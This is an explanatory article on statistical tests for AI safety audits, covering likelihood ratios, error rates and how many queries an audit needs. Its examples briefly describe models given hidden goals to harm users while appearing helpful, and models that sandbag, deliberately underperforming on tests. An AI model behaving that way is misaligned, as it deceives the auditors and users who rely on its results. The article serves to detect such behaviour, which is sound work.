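# Combining many audit queries into one test for rare unsafe behaviour in an AI model

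## Background: an audit as a choice between two hypotheses

An audit of a language model tests how the model behaves. An auditor sends it many prompts, called audit queries, scores each reply, and reaches one verdict on the model as a whole. Combining the scores into a verdict is a statistical problem, and most of the theory is older than computers.

For example, a company may want to release a model that an auditor suspects was left by training with a hidden goal of harming its users, which affects its ordinary answers only slightly. The auditor asks the model a thousand everyday questions about money, work and family. A classifier scores each reply, giving higher scores to replies that point to an unsafe model. The auditor then has to use these scores to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". The auditor could average them or look for the single worst reply, and the two methods can disagree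 about the same model.

Real audits work this way. Anthropic's published evaluation of its model Claude Opus 5 summarises the replies to single-turn harmful requests as a rate of harmless responses, and also reports how often the model refuses benign requests. The audit in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) goes further and reaches a verdict. Each model answers 196 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the audit uses one statistic computed from the model's pattern of answers to decide whether to flag it.

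### Two errors

Either verdict may be wrong. The false alarm rate, written α, is the probability that the test flags a safe model. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the probability that it flags an unsafe one. Neither rate means much without the other. For example, a test that flags every model has a detection rate of 1 but is useless, because its false alarm rate is also 1.

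Most tests compute one score for the whole set of replies and flag the model when that score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates unsafe cases from safe ones perfectly.

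*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports results in this form. Amram gave a small open model a hidden instruction to secretly want to harm the user while acting helpfully, removed every answer that looked at all suspicious, and compared the rest with answers from the same model without the instruction. A score computed from 30 answers distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram asked the model itself to distinguish them, the AUC was 0.36, worse than guessing. A score that far below 0.5 would be somewhat useful with its sign reversed, but an auditor would need labelled examples to know to reverse it.

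The AUC averages over all false alarm rates, including ones that no auditor would tolerate, so an AUC of 0.94 does not determine the detection rate at α = 1%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* instead reports results at a single threshold, set to flag 10% of 171 genuine models. At that threshold, the test flagged 28 of 31 runs of what the paper calls targeted sandbagging (sandbagging is deliberate misperformance on a test), but 11 of 31 runs of uniform sandbagging. The false alarm rate depends only on the test and on how safe models behave, while the detection rate also depends on which kind of unsafe model the auditor is looking for.

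### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, found the rule for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses that has the highest detection rate for a given limit on false alarms. They did not think probability theory alone could establish whether a particular hypothesis is true, so they looked for a rule of behaviour that would seldom be wrong in the long run. This led them to fix the false alarm rate first and then maximise the detection rate.

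Let x stand for everything the auditor observes. With one query, x is one reply. With a thousand queries x is the whole list, which counts as a single observation from a much larger space, as Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, points out. Write P0(x) for the probability of x if the model is safe and P1(x) for its probability if the model is unsafe. Suppose for now that all of an unsafe model's replies follow P1; a model that misbehaves only in a small share ε of its replies needs a different P1 for the list. The likelihood ratio is

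Λ(x) = P1(x) / P0(x).

The lemma applies to any test that flags the model when Λ(x) > c, passes it when Λ(x) < c, and flags it with some fixed probability when Λ(x) = c, for some threshold c > 0. If such a test has a false alarm rate of α, then no test with a false alarm rate of α or less has a higher detection rate.

The proof takes a few lines. Describe any test by a function φ(x) between 0 and 1, the probability that the test flags the model after the auditor has seen x. Its false alarm rate is the sum of φ(x)·P0(x) over all possible x, and its detection rate is the sum of φ(x)·P1(x). Call the likelihood-ratio test φ\* and let φ be any rival whose false alarm rate is at most α. Consider, for each x, the product

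(φ\*(x) − φ(x)) · (P1(x) − c·P0(x)).

Where Λ(x) > c, the second factor is positive and φ\*(x) = 1, so the first factor cannot be negative. Where Λ(x) < c, the second factor is negative and φ\*(x) = 0, so the first factor cannot be positive. Where Λ(x) = c the product is zero. It is therefore never negative, and neither is its sum over all x:

(detection rate of φ\* − detection rate of φ) − c · (α − false alarm rate of φ) ≥ 0.

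The rival's false-alarm rate is at most α, so the second bracket is nonnegative. The first bracket is therefore nonnegative too, which proves the claim. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

The false-alarm probability can total at most α. Flagging an outcome x adds P0(x) to that total and P1(x) to the probability of detection, so it makes sense to start with the outcomes where P1(x)/P0(x) is largest. Stanford's *Simple alternatives and the Neyman-Pearson lemma* (2016), a set of lecture notes, motivates the rule in a similar way.

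Only the order in which a score ranks the outcomes matters here. Ngairangbam and Spannowsky (2026), in *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification*, put the condition exactly: a classifier is optimal at every false alarm rate if and only if it is a monotonic function of the likelihood ratio. A classifier with badly calibrated outputs can thus still be the best possible test on a single observation. (Adding up its outputs over many replies is another matter, since sums depend on the sizes of the numbers and not just on their order.)

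### An example with three kinds of reply

Suppose the auditor may send only one query, and the reply will be one of three kinds with known probabilities. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | P0 (safe model) | P1 (unsafe model) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Evasive | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

With a threshold between 3.3 and 10, the test flags the model only after a harmful reply, and has a false alarm rate of 0.01 and a detection rate of 0.10. With a threshold between 0.67 and 3.3, the test also flags the model after an evasive reply, which raises the false alarm rate to 0.10 and the detection rate to 0.40. The harmful reply ranks first because a safe model hardly ever produces it, even though the unsafe model gives evasive replies three times as often as harmful ones.

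A rival test that flags only evasive replies has a false alarm rate of 0.09 and a detection rate of 0.30. The likelihood-ratio test can have the same false alarm rate by flagging every harmful reply and a random eight in nine of the evasive ones, which gives it a detection rate of 0.37.

Random choice of this kind fills the gaps between the false alarm rates that a discrete test can reach. Dudley gives an example, also with three outcomes, in which the false alarm rate is limited to 5%. The best test without randomness has a detection rate of 0.2%, and the best randomized test has one of 33%. Few people would want to decide at random whether to hold back a model, but with many replies the attainable false alarm rates usually lie close together, so randomizing makes little difference.

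The AUC of this one-query test is 0.65, which is realistic for a weak signal. Amram used a score to distinguish number sequences written by a model instructed to love owls from those written by a model instructed to love trains, and found an AUC of 0.62 with one sequence and 0.96 with 30.

Which threshold should the auditor choose? If the auditor can state how likely the model was to be unsafe before the audit, and how bad each error would be, Dudley gives the value that minimizes the expected loss:

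c = (prior probability of safe × cost of a false alarm) / (prior probability of unsafe × cost of a miss).

Suppose one model in ten is unsafe. If both errors are equally bad, c is 9 and only a harmful reply justifies flagging the model. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, c falls to 3 and an evasive reply is enough. If a miss is twenty times as bad, c is 0.45, below every ratio in the table. The auditor should then flag the model whatever it replies, so the query was not worth sending and the audit needs more queries.

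The same arithmetic works in odds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a safety evaluation as evidence that multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio. In the example, a harmful reply raises the odds that the model is unsafe from 1:9 to 10:9, slightly better than even.

### What the lemma takes for granted

The lemma requires both distributions, P0 and P1, and an auditor seldom has either. Amram's experiment is a rare case where both are available, because the researcher wrote the hidden instructions and could read the probabilities that the generating model assigned to each reply. Using those probabilities, ten replies were enough to separate an owl-loving model from an eagle-loving one perfectly. An auditor in the field would not know the instruction and often would not have the model's probabilities either. For that situation, Amram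 estimates the probabilities with the model as it was before chat training, conditioned on a short description of each suspected trait. With 30 replies on the same task, this method reached an AUC of 0.84 for number sequences and 0.82 for text. It is less accurate because it uses an estimated ratio, and the lemma's guarantee holds only for the exact one.

"Unsafe" behaviour also rarely follows a single distribution. Neyman and Pearson distinguished simple hypotheses, which fix every probability, from composite ones, which leave some parameters open, and the lemma as stated above covers only simple hypotheses. Sometimes one test is still best against every alternative in a composite hypothesis. The Stanford notes give an example in which scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the mean is 0 under one hypothesis and μ under the other. The best test is the same for every positive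 μ, and it flags when the average score is high. If μ might also be negative, no single test is best against all the alternatives. An auditor who fears several kinds of misbehaviour is probably in the second situation, and the gap between targeted and uniform sandbagging suggests how much this can matter.

The auditor must also choose the false alarm rate. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, and wrote that striking the balance "must be left to the investigator". Dudley describes the conventional values of 5%, 1% and 0.1% as rather arbitrary. The data may not have a natural cut-off either. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), the share of cases flagged fell almost in a straight line for all 11 models as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.5, with no gap between good and bad behaviour. A strict limit is also hard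 to check because it depends on so few models. With 171 genuine models, a 10% limit rests on about 17 of them and a 1% limit would rest on about two.

### Independent replies

The likelihood ratio for a thousand replies is the probability of the whole list under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and nobody can tabulate the probabilities of such long lists. Auditors therefore usually assume that the replies are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every reply comes from the same distribution and none affects another. The ratio for the list is then the product of the ratios for the individual replies.

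Some audits are designed so that a model's replies are close to independent draws from one distribution. In *SLICE*, Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) did this by sending each query as a separate call, with the same prompt and no conversation history. When the prompts differ, the auditor can pick them at random from a large pool and treat each prompt together with its reply as one draw. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which concerns whether a model saw test questions during training, makes that assumption about its test items. The draws may not be independent if the queries share a conversation or the prompts merely reword one another.

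### One sample or the pool?

The question of whether it is better to look at one sample or at the pool can mean three different things, which have different answers.

An auditor can train a classifier on single replies or on whole sets of replies, with one label for each set. Nachman and Thaler (2021) studied this choice in particle physics in *E Pluribus Unum Ex Machina*, after several groups had begun to train classifiers on many collisions at once. A thousand collisions hold more information than one, but Nachman and Thaler distinguish the information in a data set from the information needed to encode the function that a classifier learns. An auditor can train on single replies and still base the decision on a thousand of them by combining the classifier's outputs.

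Or the question may be whether to base the verdict on the worst reply or the average. In the invented example, suppose ten independent queries return nine plain replies and one harmful one. That result is about four times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one, because the unsafe model should have produced more evasive and harmful replies. Seven plain and three evasive replies are about twice as likely from the unsafe model. A rule based only on the worst reply gets both cases wrong. With other distributions it can be nearly the best rule, especially when unsafe replies are rare and unmistakable.

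Labelling a reply is also a different task from judging the AI model. Under a fully specified IID model of the replies, the other 999 replies do not change the probability that a given reply is unsafe, though they add evidence about the AI model that wrote them. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) explains this for single events in a sample.

The auditor still has to choose which queries to send, and one that discriminates sharply between the two hypotheses can provide as much evidence as thousands of weak ones. Cortinovis and colleagues asked two models from the Qwen family for a random number between 1 and 100, 28,000 times each. The larger model answered 42 in 92% of its replies and the smaller one did so only nine times, so a single 42 is nearly enough to identify the larger model.

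Kaur uses illustrative numbers to show the difference. If a procedure elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure divides the odds of "unsafe" by nine. A fixed set of prompts that elicits harm once in a thousand tries from an unsafe model, and once in two thousand from a safe one, needs about 4,400 clean replies to reduce the odds by the same factor. The first procedure is more informative entirely because of the larger gap between its two rates. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones gives no evidence, despite its high success rate.

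## How the evidence of independent replies adds up

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the n replies. If they are IID, the likelihood ratio for the list is the product of the single-reply ratios:

Λ(x₁, …, xₙ) = Λ(x₁) · Λ(x₂) · … · Λ(xₙ), where Λ(xᵢ) = P1(xᵢ) / P0(xᵢ).

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test compares this product with a threshold c. Taking logarithms (natural ones throughout) preserves the order and turns the product into a sum. The best test flags the model when

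S = log Λ(x₁) + log Λ(x₂) + … + log Λ(xₙ) > log c.

The summed score S has no term that depends on two replies at once, so if the replies are independent and identically distributed (IID), a classifier that reads them together gains no evidence beyond S.

In the invented example with three kinds of reply, a plain reply adds −0.41 to the sum, an evasive reply adds 1.20 and a harmful reply adds 2.30. One harmful reply therefore offsets between five and six plain ones, and one evasive reply offsets about three.

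Many audits record only whether a judge marked each reply as unsafe. Suppose the judge marks a share p0 of a safe model's replies and a larger share p1 of an unsafe model's. If the judge marks K of the n replies, the sum is

S = K · log(p1/p0) + (n − K) · log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)),

which rises with K. The best test is then a plain count, as *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows in a study of how to divide scoring work between AI and people. An auditor who has only yes/no labels loses nothing by reporting the rate of unsafe replies, although reducing the replies to yes/no labels may itself have lost a good deal.

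### Getting the ratio from a classifier

An auditor who does not know P0 and P1 may still have example replies from models believed to be safe and from models deliberately made unsafe. A classifier trained to tell these two groups apart gives the ratio.

Suppose half of the training replies come from each group, and let c(x) be the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1 (not the threshold c). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, charges −log c(x) for a reply from an unsafe model and −log(1 − c(x)) for one from a safe model. Up to a constant factor, the average charge for a particular reply x is

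−P1(x) · log c(x) − P0(x) · log(1 − c(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to c(x) to zero gives P1(x)/c(x) = P0(x)/(1 − c(x)), and therefore

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = P1(x) / P0(x) = Λ(x).

A flexible classifier with enough training data approaches this minimum. Nachman and Thaler list other losses that lead to the same ratio, including the mean squared error. To get the summed score, the auditor adds log(c/(1 − c)) over the replies. In a neural network whose last step is the standard sigmoid function, log(c/(1 − c)) is the input to that step, so the auditor can add those inputs directly.

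Adding up the outputs c themselves gives a different, worse test. In the three-kinds example, the output is 0.40 for a plain reply, 0.77 for an evasive one and 0.91 for a harmful one. For two harmful replies and eight plain ones, the outputs add up to 5.02 and the likelihood ratio is 3.9. For three evasive replies and seven plain ones, the outputs add up to 5.11, but the likelihood ratio is only 2.2. The sums therefore rank the two sets in the wrong order, even though the outputs rank single replies correctly.

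The training labels here record which model wrote a reply. A judge that instead rates how harmful a reply looks does not produce likelihood ratios, but its ratings can be converted into them. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe, 2015) gives a way to do this. The auditor collects the judge's ratings on replies from known safe and known unsafe models, estimates how often each rating occurs in each group, and divides the unsafe group's frequency by the safe group's. If 2% of the safe models' replies and 6% of the unsafe models' replies get a rating of 7, that rating has a likelihood ratio of 3 and adds its natural log, 1.1, to the sum.

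Cranmer and colleagues prove that this conversion recovers Λ(x) exactly whenever the score is a strictly monotonic function of it. If the score is a poor guide to Λ(x), the test loses power, but its false alarm rate is still correct provided the two sets of frequencies are. Estimating frequencies of a single number is also much easier than estimating probabilities of whole texts. (Errors in the estimated ratios add up along with the evidence, which matters more as n grows.)

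### Unequal classes and sets of unequal size

Examples from unsafe models are usually the scarcer kind. If they make up a share π of the training replies, the same calculation gives

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = [π / (1 − π)] · Λ(x).

The auditor has to divide by the class odds π/(1 − π). Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) note in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* that the numbers of training examples in the two classes give a good enough estimate of these odds. With nine safe replies for every unsafe one, the odds are 1/9. A reply that is equally likely from either model then gets an output of 0.1 and uncorrected log-odds of −2.2, although it carries no evidence. The correction adds log 9 = 2.2 to every reply's log-odds.

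Leaving the correction out shifts the sum by n · log(π/(1 − π)). If every model answers the same number of queries, all the sums shift by the same amount, so their order and the AUC don't change. If an auditor sets the threshold from the sums of known safe models, the threshold shifts by that amount too, and each model gets the same verdict as before.

Leaving out the correction is misleading when the sets of replies differ in size. Suppose one model gives 20 replies and another gives 50, and none of the replies favours either hypothesis. The uncorrected sums are −44 and −110, so the model that answered more queries looks much safer. An AUC computed over audits of different lengths would partly measure those lengths. Dividing each sum by n would remove the distortion, but it would also discard information about the amount of evidence. An average of 0.1 per reply is weak evidence after 20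 replies but overwhelming after 2,000.

The corrected sum S has the same meaning at every n, because exp(S) is the factor by which the replies multiply the odds that the model is unsafe. Dudley's threshold, which minimises expected loss, therefore applies at any n. A threshold that holds the false alarm rate at 1% must change with n, because the sums for safe models shift and spread out as n grows.

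### A case with normal scores

Nachman and Thaler illustrate the argument with the simplest weak signal. Each score follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and in audit terms the mean is +0.1 if the model is unsafe and −0.1 if it is safe. The two curves overlap almost entirely, and 46% of an unsafe model's replies score below zero. The log-likelihood ratio of one reply is

log Λ(x) = ½(x + 0.1)² − ½(x − 0.1)² = 0.2x,

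so the summed score is 0.2 times the total of the raw scores.

The total of n scores has a mean of +0.1n or −0.1n and a standard deviation of √n. The separation d, which is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, is

d = 0.2n / √n = 0.2√n.

The gap between the mean totals of safe and unsafe models grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of each total grows only as √n. The AUC is the probability that a random total from an unsafe model exceeds one from a safe model. The difference between two such totals has mean 0.2n and standard deviation √(2n), so the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d = 0.2√n and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is Φ(d − 2.33).

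| Replies | Separation | AUC | Detection rate at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.673 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 300 | 3.46 | 0.993 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | above 0.9999 | above 99.99% |

With 100 replies the AUC looks respectable, but at a false alarm rate of 1% the test still misses nearly two-thirds of unsafe models. Because total separation grows with the square root of the number of replies, a classifier that doubles the separation per reply needs only a quarter as many queries to reach the same detection rate.

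For normal scores of equal variance, the AUC for one reply fixes the AUC for n replies:

Φ⁻¹(AUC for n replies) = √n · Φ⁻¹(AUC for one reply).

Real scores are seldom exactly normal, but the formula is still useful for checking whether evidence adds up as it would if the replies were independent. For Amram's number sequences from owl-loving and train-loving models, the AUC was 0.62 for one sequence. The formula then predicts an AUC of 0.95 for 30 sequences, and Amram measured 0.96.

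*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, which was to tell whether particular texts had been in the training data of Pythia 6.9B, an open language model. The researchers trained a linear function to combine ten weak indicators into one score per paragraph, then compared a collection's average score with the average for texts known to be outside the training data. The table compares their AUCs with those the square-root formula gives for 500 independent paragraphs.

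| Source of the texts | One paragraph | Formula, 500 paragraphs | Measured, 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.528 | 0.94 | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.90 | 0.844 |
| Hacker News | 0.511 | 0.73 | 0.709 |

Signals that are almost invisible in a single paragraph clearly add up. The close agreement is partly luck, though. The Hacker News figure has an uncertainty of ±0.34. A document also usually holds several paragraphs, so 500 documents should have done better than 500 paragraphs. For the scientific papers, single documents reached an AUC of 0.697, and the formula then gives almost 1 for a collection of 500. The evidence from whole documents added up more slowly than independent evidence would, perhaps because the documents' scores were not independent.

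### How fast the errors fall

For large n, the error rates of the best test fall exponentially, and the rate depends on which errors the auditor wants to reduce.

Suppose the auditor fixes the false alarm rate and asks only how quickly the misses disappear. The Chernoff-Stein lemma, which Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, state as the starting point for sharper results, gives the answer: the lowest possible miss rate falls roughly as exp(−n · D(P0||P1)). Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

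D(P0||P1) = sum over x of P0(x) · log(P0(x)/P1(x)).

Each reply from a safe model changes the sum by −D on average, where D is short for D(P0||P1), so after n replies the sum lies near −nD, give or take a multiple of √n. To keep the false alarm rate fixed, the threshold has to stay close to that value. A miss occurs when an unsafe model produces a list of replies whose sum also falls that low. By the definition of the likelihood ratio, a list with a sum of −nD is exp(nD) times less likely to come from the unsafe model than from the safe one. Such lists make up nearly all of what safe models produce, so their total probability under the unsafe model is about exp(−nD).

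The divergence also measures how much evidence is lost when the judge uses coarser labels. In the example with three kinds of reply, D(P0||P1) is 0.234 per reply. If the judge records only whether a reply was harmful, the divergence drops to 0.071, and a large enough audit needs more than three times as many queries for the same miss rate. If the judge gives evasive and harmful replies the same label, the divergence is 0.226, almost as high as with all three labels. An auditor limited to yes/no labels would therefore do much better in this example by counting evasive replies along with harmful ones.

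When both errors have to shrink together, the rate is the Chernoff information,

C = −log of the minimum, over λ between 0 and 1, of the sum over x of P0(x)^λ · P1(x)^(1−λ).

The same rate governs the average error when the auditor has fixed prior probabilities for the two hypotheses. For two normal distributions with equal variance σ² and means a distance m apart, the formulas in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Nielsen, 2022) reduce to D = m²/(2σ²) and C = m²/(8σ²). With m = 0.2 and σ = 1, these are 0.02 and 0.005 per reply. D is four times C because the threshold is in a different place. With a fixed false alarm rate, the threshold stays a constant number of standard deviations from the safe mean, so the test misses an unsafe model only if its result falls short of the unsafe mean by almost the whole separation. When the two error rates must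 be equal, the threshold lies halfway between the means. The exponent of a normal curve depends on the square of the distance, so half the distance gives a quarter of the rate.

A first estimate of the number of queries is the logarithm of one over the tolerated error, divided by the rate. For normally distributed scores, the detection-rate formula above gives the exact number.

| False alarm rate | Miss rate | Guess from D | Guess from C | Exact |
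|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 231 | 922 | 542 |
| 1% | one in a million | 691 | – | 1,254 |
| one in a million | one in a million | – | 2,764 | 2,260 |

An auditor who planned with D alone would send fewer than half the queries needed in the first case, and only slightly more than half in the second. Planning with C would lead the auditor to send more queries than needed, which is the safer error.

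The reason D does so badly is a correction that shrinks slowly. Lungu and Kontoyiannis give the logarithm of the best miss rate as

−nD − √n · σ_L · Φ⁻¹(α) − ½ log n, plus a bounded term,

where σ_L is the standard deviation of one reply's log-likelihood ratio under a safe model. For a strict α, Φ⁻¹(α) is negative, so the second term raises the miss rate. In the normal case with 542 replies and α = 1%, the first term is −10.8 and the second +10.8. They cancel, and the remaining terms account for the whole of the miss rate.

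Lungu and Kontoyiannis show the same problem with 50 yes/no observations that come out "yes" 60% of the time under one hypothesis and 25% under the other. If the error probability under the first hypothesis is limited to 1.6%, the lowest possible error probability under the second is about one in a thousand, while exp(−nD) gives one in a million. The square-root correction doesn't fix this when the limit is very strict. At a limit of 0.006%, it gives an error probability of 84, which is impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1.

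Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that query estimates based on the Chernoff information C are right up to a constant factor when the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, but can go wrong when one is rare. Their counterexample can be adapted to an audit. Suppose a safe model never gives an unsafe reply and an unsafe one does so 1% of the time. One model in a thousand is unsafe, and the auditor wants to be wrong about only one model in ten thousand. The estimate from C is about 920 queries, but 230 are enough, because passing every model without testing it would already be wrong only once in a thousand, and the audit only has to cut that error tenfold. If instead one model in a thousand were safe, the auditor would need about 920.

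For equally likely hypotheses, *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) bounds the number of queries needed with explicit constants, and the upper bound is about four times the lower one. In the normal case, for an average error of 1%, the bounds are 196 and 783 queries and the exact number is 542, so the bounds are close enough for planning how many queries to run.

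Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, used the Chernoff rate to answer an argument that nobody could reliably detect AI-written text. That argument started from the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is 0.1 for a single text, no detector's AUC on single texts can exceed about 0.6. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that someone checking whether an account is a bot can read many of its posts, and that the distance for n independent posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Their reply is correct if the posts are independent, but detection can still take many texts. The number in their bound grows with the inverse square of the single-text distance, so a distance one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many texts.

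An auditor who does not know P0 and P1 has to estimate the rate used in all these calculations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which concerns services that secretly substitute one model for another, proposes running a small pilot before the audit. This works well when single replies are informative, as they can be in that setting because the prompts restrict the visible answer to a few known symbols. The signal in the normal case is too weak for a small pilot. With 50 replies from each kind of model, the estimated difference in means has a standard error of 0.2, as large as the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 800 replies from each, more than the 542 needed for the audit. The auditor can at least use the same labelled replies to plan many audits.

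### Comparing one reply with a set

Suppose one team trains a single-reply classifier on the normal scores and reports an AUC of 0.556, and another trains a set classifier on lists of ten replies and reports 0.65. Adding up the first team's log-likelihood ratios over the same lists would give an AUC of 0.673, so the first team's classifier would do better on those lists despite its lower reported AUC.

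The two reported AUCs are for different tasks. An AUC of 0.556 is the probability of ranking one reply from the unsafe model above one from the safe model, and no method can do better for these distributions. An AUC of 0.65 is the probability of ranking a set of ten replies from the unsafe model above a set of ten from the safe model, which is easier because ten replies carry more evidence than one. Nachman and Thaler plot a curve for one event beside a curve for ten, but they call this "not a relevant comparison" for the same reason. Likewise, the rise from 0.528 to 0.943 in the work of Puerto and colleagues measures the value of more text. It does not show that a classifier trained on whole collections would beat one trained on paragraphs.

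To learn which classifier is better, an auditor has to give both the same sets of replies, turn the single-reply outputs into a summed score, and compare the two at the same n. The theory sets an upper bound on how well either method can perform, and the summed score reaches it when the ratios are exact. Which method comes closer after training on a limited number of replies has to be tested, and Nachman and Thaler did so with neural networks on these same two normal distributions.

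## Training on single examples compared with training on whole sets

Nachman and Thaler's paper is about particle collisions, not language models or safety audits. Some physicists who had trained classifiers on many collisions at once argued that training on single collisions was not good enough. Nachman and Thaler replied that, by the product rule, both kinds of training can use the same information when the collisions are independent and identically distributed (IID). They also found that training on single collisions was more effective in the cases they studied, but this claim is weaker and depends on the networks and the data.

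Particle collisions fit the theory's assumption of independent examples unusually well. Detectors record only a tiny fraction of collisions, so two successive ones almost never both enter the data, and any influence of one on the next is negligible. Simulated collisions are independent except for flaws in the random number generator.

### Three experiments

In each experiment, Nachman and Thaler trained one network on single events and added up its log-likelihood ratios over a set. They compared this summed score with networks that took the whole set as input and learned from one label per set.

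The first comparison used the two normal distributions from the previous section. The single-event network took one number as input and the set classifier took a list of ten, but both had two hidden layers of 128 units. Both were trained on 50,000 events, grouped into 5,000 lists for the set classifier. Their ROC curves on lists of ten were nearly identical, with the single-event network's summed score perhaps slightly ahead. The single-event network also did essentially as well as the exact formula, so no method could have done much better.

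The next task was to find a hypothetical heavy particle that decays into two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Ordinary collisions also produce pairs of jets, and the classifiers had to distinguish the two sources from four measurements per event. Nachman and Thaler used sets of only three events because the sources are so different that larger sets would have been too easy to classify. With about 100,000 events for training and testing, the summed score clearly beat a network that read all twelve measurements in a set as one list.

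One reason is that the list network has separate weights for the first, second and third event, so it must learn from examples that their order does not matter. Sorting the events by the mass of their leading jet, which gave every set a standard order, improved the list network a little. A network built to ignore order came much closer to the summed score but did not surpass it.

The last experiment compared simulated collisions in which the top quark, a heavy elementary particle, had a mass of either 172.5 or 175 GeV. It used 1.5 million events per mass, again with four measurements per event, and sets of 20 events. This is a more realistic use of sets, because a single collision isn't enough to tell such close masses apart. The list network was hardly better than a classifier given a single event. Twenty events can come in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and the network had to learn that all of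 them are equivalent. Sorting the events again helped a little. The network that ignores order came close to the final accuracy of the summed score, but the summed score was still noticeably better.

The two methods differed more in how fast they learned. Nachman and Thaler fixed the threshold so that half of the 172.5 GeV sets passed, and tracked the share of 175 GeV sets that wrongly passed as training progressed. Single-event training reduced this share much faster. They measured speed in passes through the data rather than hours of computing, because the networks had different structures and computing time would also have depended on those.

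### A set classifier that ignores order

The network that ignores order has a design from *Deep Sets* (2017). It computes

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = F(Φ(x₁) + Φ(x₂) + … + Φ(xₙ)).

The encoder Φ turns each event into a list of numbers, 128 of them in these experiments. The network adds these lists together, and a second network F turns the total into a verdict. The order of the events does not affect the total, so it does not affect the verdict. The encoder uses the same weights for every event, so it learns from all 20 events in a set, while each part of a list network learns only from the events in its own position. Φ and F train together, using only the labels of whole sets.

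*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the total as a learned sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps all the information relevant to the question. For two fully specified hypotheses and IID replies, a single number, the summed score, is enough, but more complicated questions may need more than one number. *Learning to Infer* (2026), which is about estimating parameters, points out that compressing a data set into a fixed-size summary may lose information that an efficient estimate needs. It proposes a network that goes back to the observations as its estimate improves.

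Since one number is enough in the simple case, Nachman and Thaler also built a restricted set classifier. They let Φ output a single number and fixed the last step as

F = exp(S) / (1 + exp(S)), with S = Φ(x₁) + … + Φ(xₙ).

This is the sigmoid function, so the network's log-odds for a set are S. If training succeeds, S equals the sum of the events' log-likelihood ratios for every set. This includes a set of n identical events, so Φ(x) must equal log Λ(x). The encoder is then a single-event classifier, although it was trained only with labels for sets.

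On the normal distributions, the restricted network did at least as well as the unrestricted list network, and its encoder was nearly as good as a classifier trained directly on single events. On the jets, fixing the last step barely reduced performance, but the extracted encoder was somewhat worse than the directly trained classifier. Combining events in more complicated ways therefore gave little or no benefit on these IID data.

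An auditor would rarely need to extract a single-reply classifier this way, because if a set of replies comes from a model known to be unsafe, the auditor can label each reply "from an unsafe model" and train on single replies directly.

### Why training on sets can be slower

Nachman and Thaler explain the slower learning by comparing the two training losses near their minimum. They use a loss whose minimum is the likelihood ratio itself. In audit terms, a network with output f(x) pays −log f(x) for a reply from an unsafe model and f(x) − 1 for a reply from a safe one. The average loss is

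L = −∫ P1(x) log f(x) dx + ∫ P0(x) f(x) dx − 1,

which is smallest when f(x) = P1(x)/P0(x).

Now apply the same loss to sets of n replies, and let the output for a set be the product f(x₁) · … · f(xₙ), which is the correct form for IID replies. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the first term is simply multiplied by n. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the second term is raised to the power n:

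L = −n ∫ P1(x) log f(x) dx + (∫ P0(x) f(x) dx)ⁿ − 1.

Suppose training has nearly finished, so that f(x) = Λ(x) + e(x) with a small error e(x). Expanding both losses to second order gives the amount by which each exceeds its minimum. For single replies it is

∫ (P0(x) e(x))² / (2 P1(x)) dx.

For sets, after division by n, it is

∫ (P0(x) e(x))² / (2 P1(x)) dx + ((n − 1)/2) · (∫ P0(x) e(x) dx)².

The single-reply loss adds up a separate penalty for each possible reply, so gradient descent can correct the error on one reply independently of the others. The extra term in the set loss squares the average error over all safe replies, so the correction for each safe reply depends on the errors on all of them. Even where f(x) is already correct, the gradient pushes it away from the correct value until the average error is zero.

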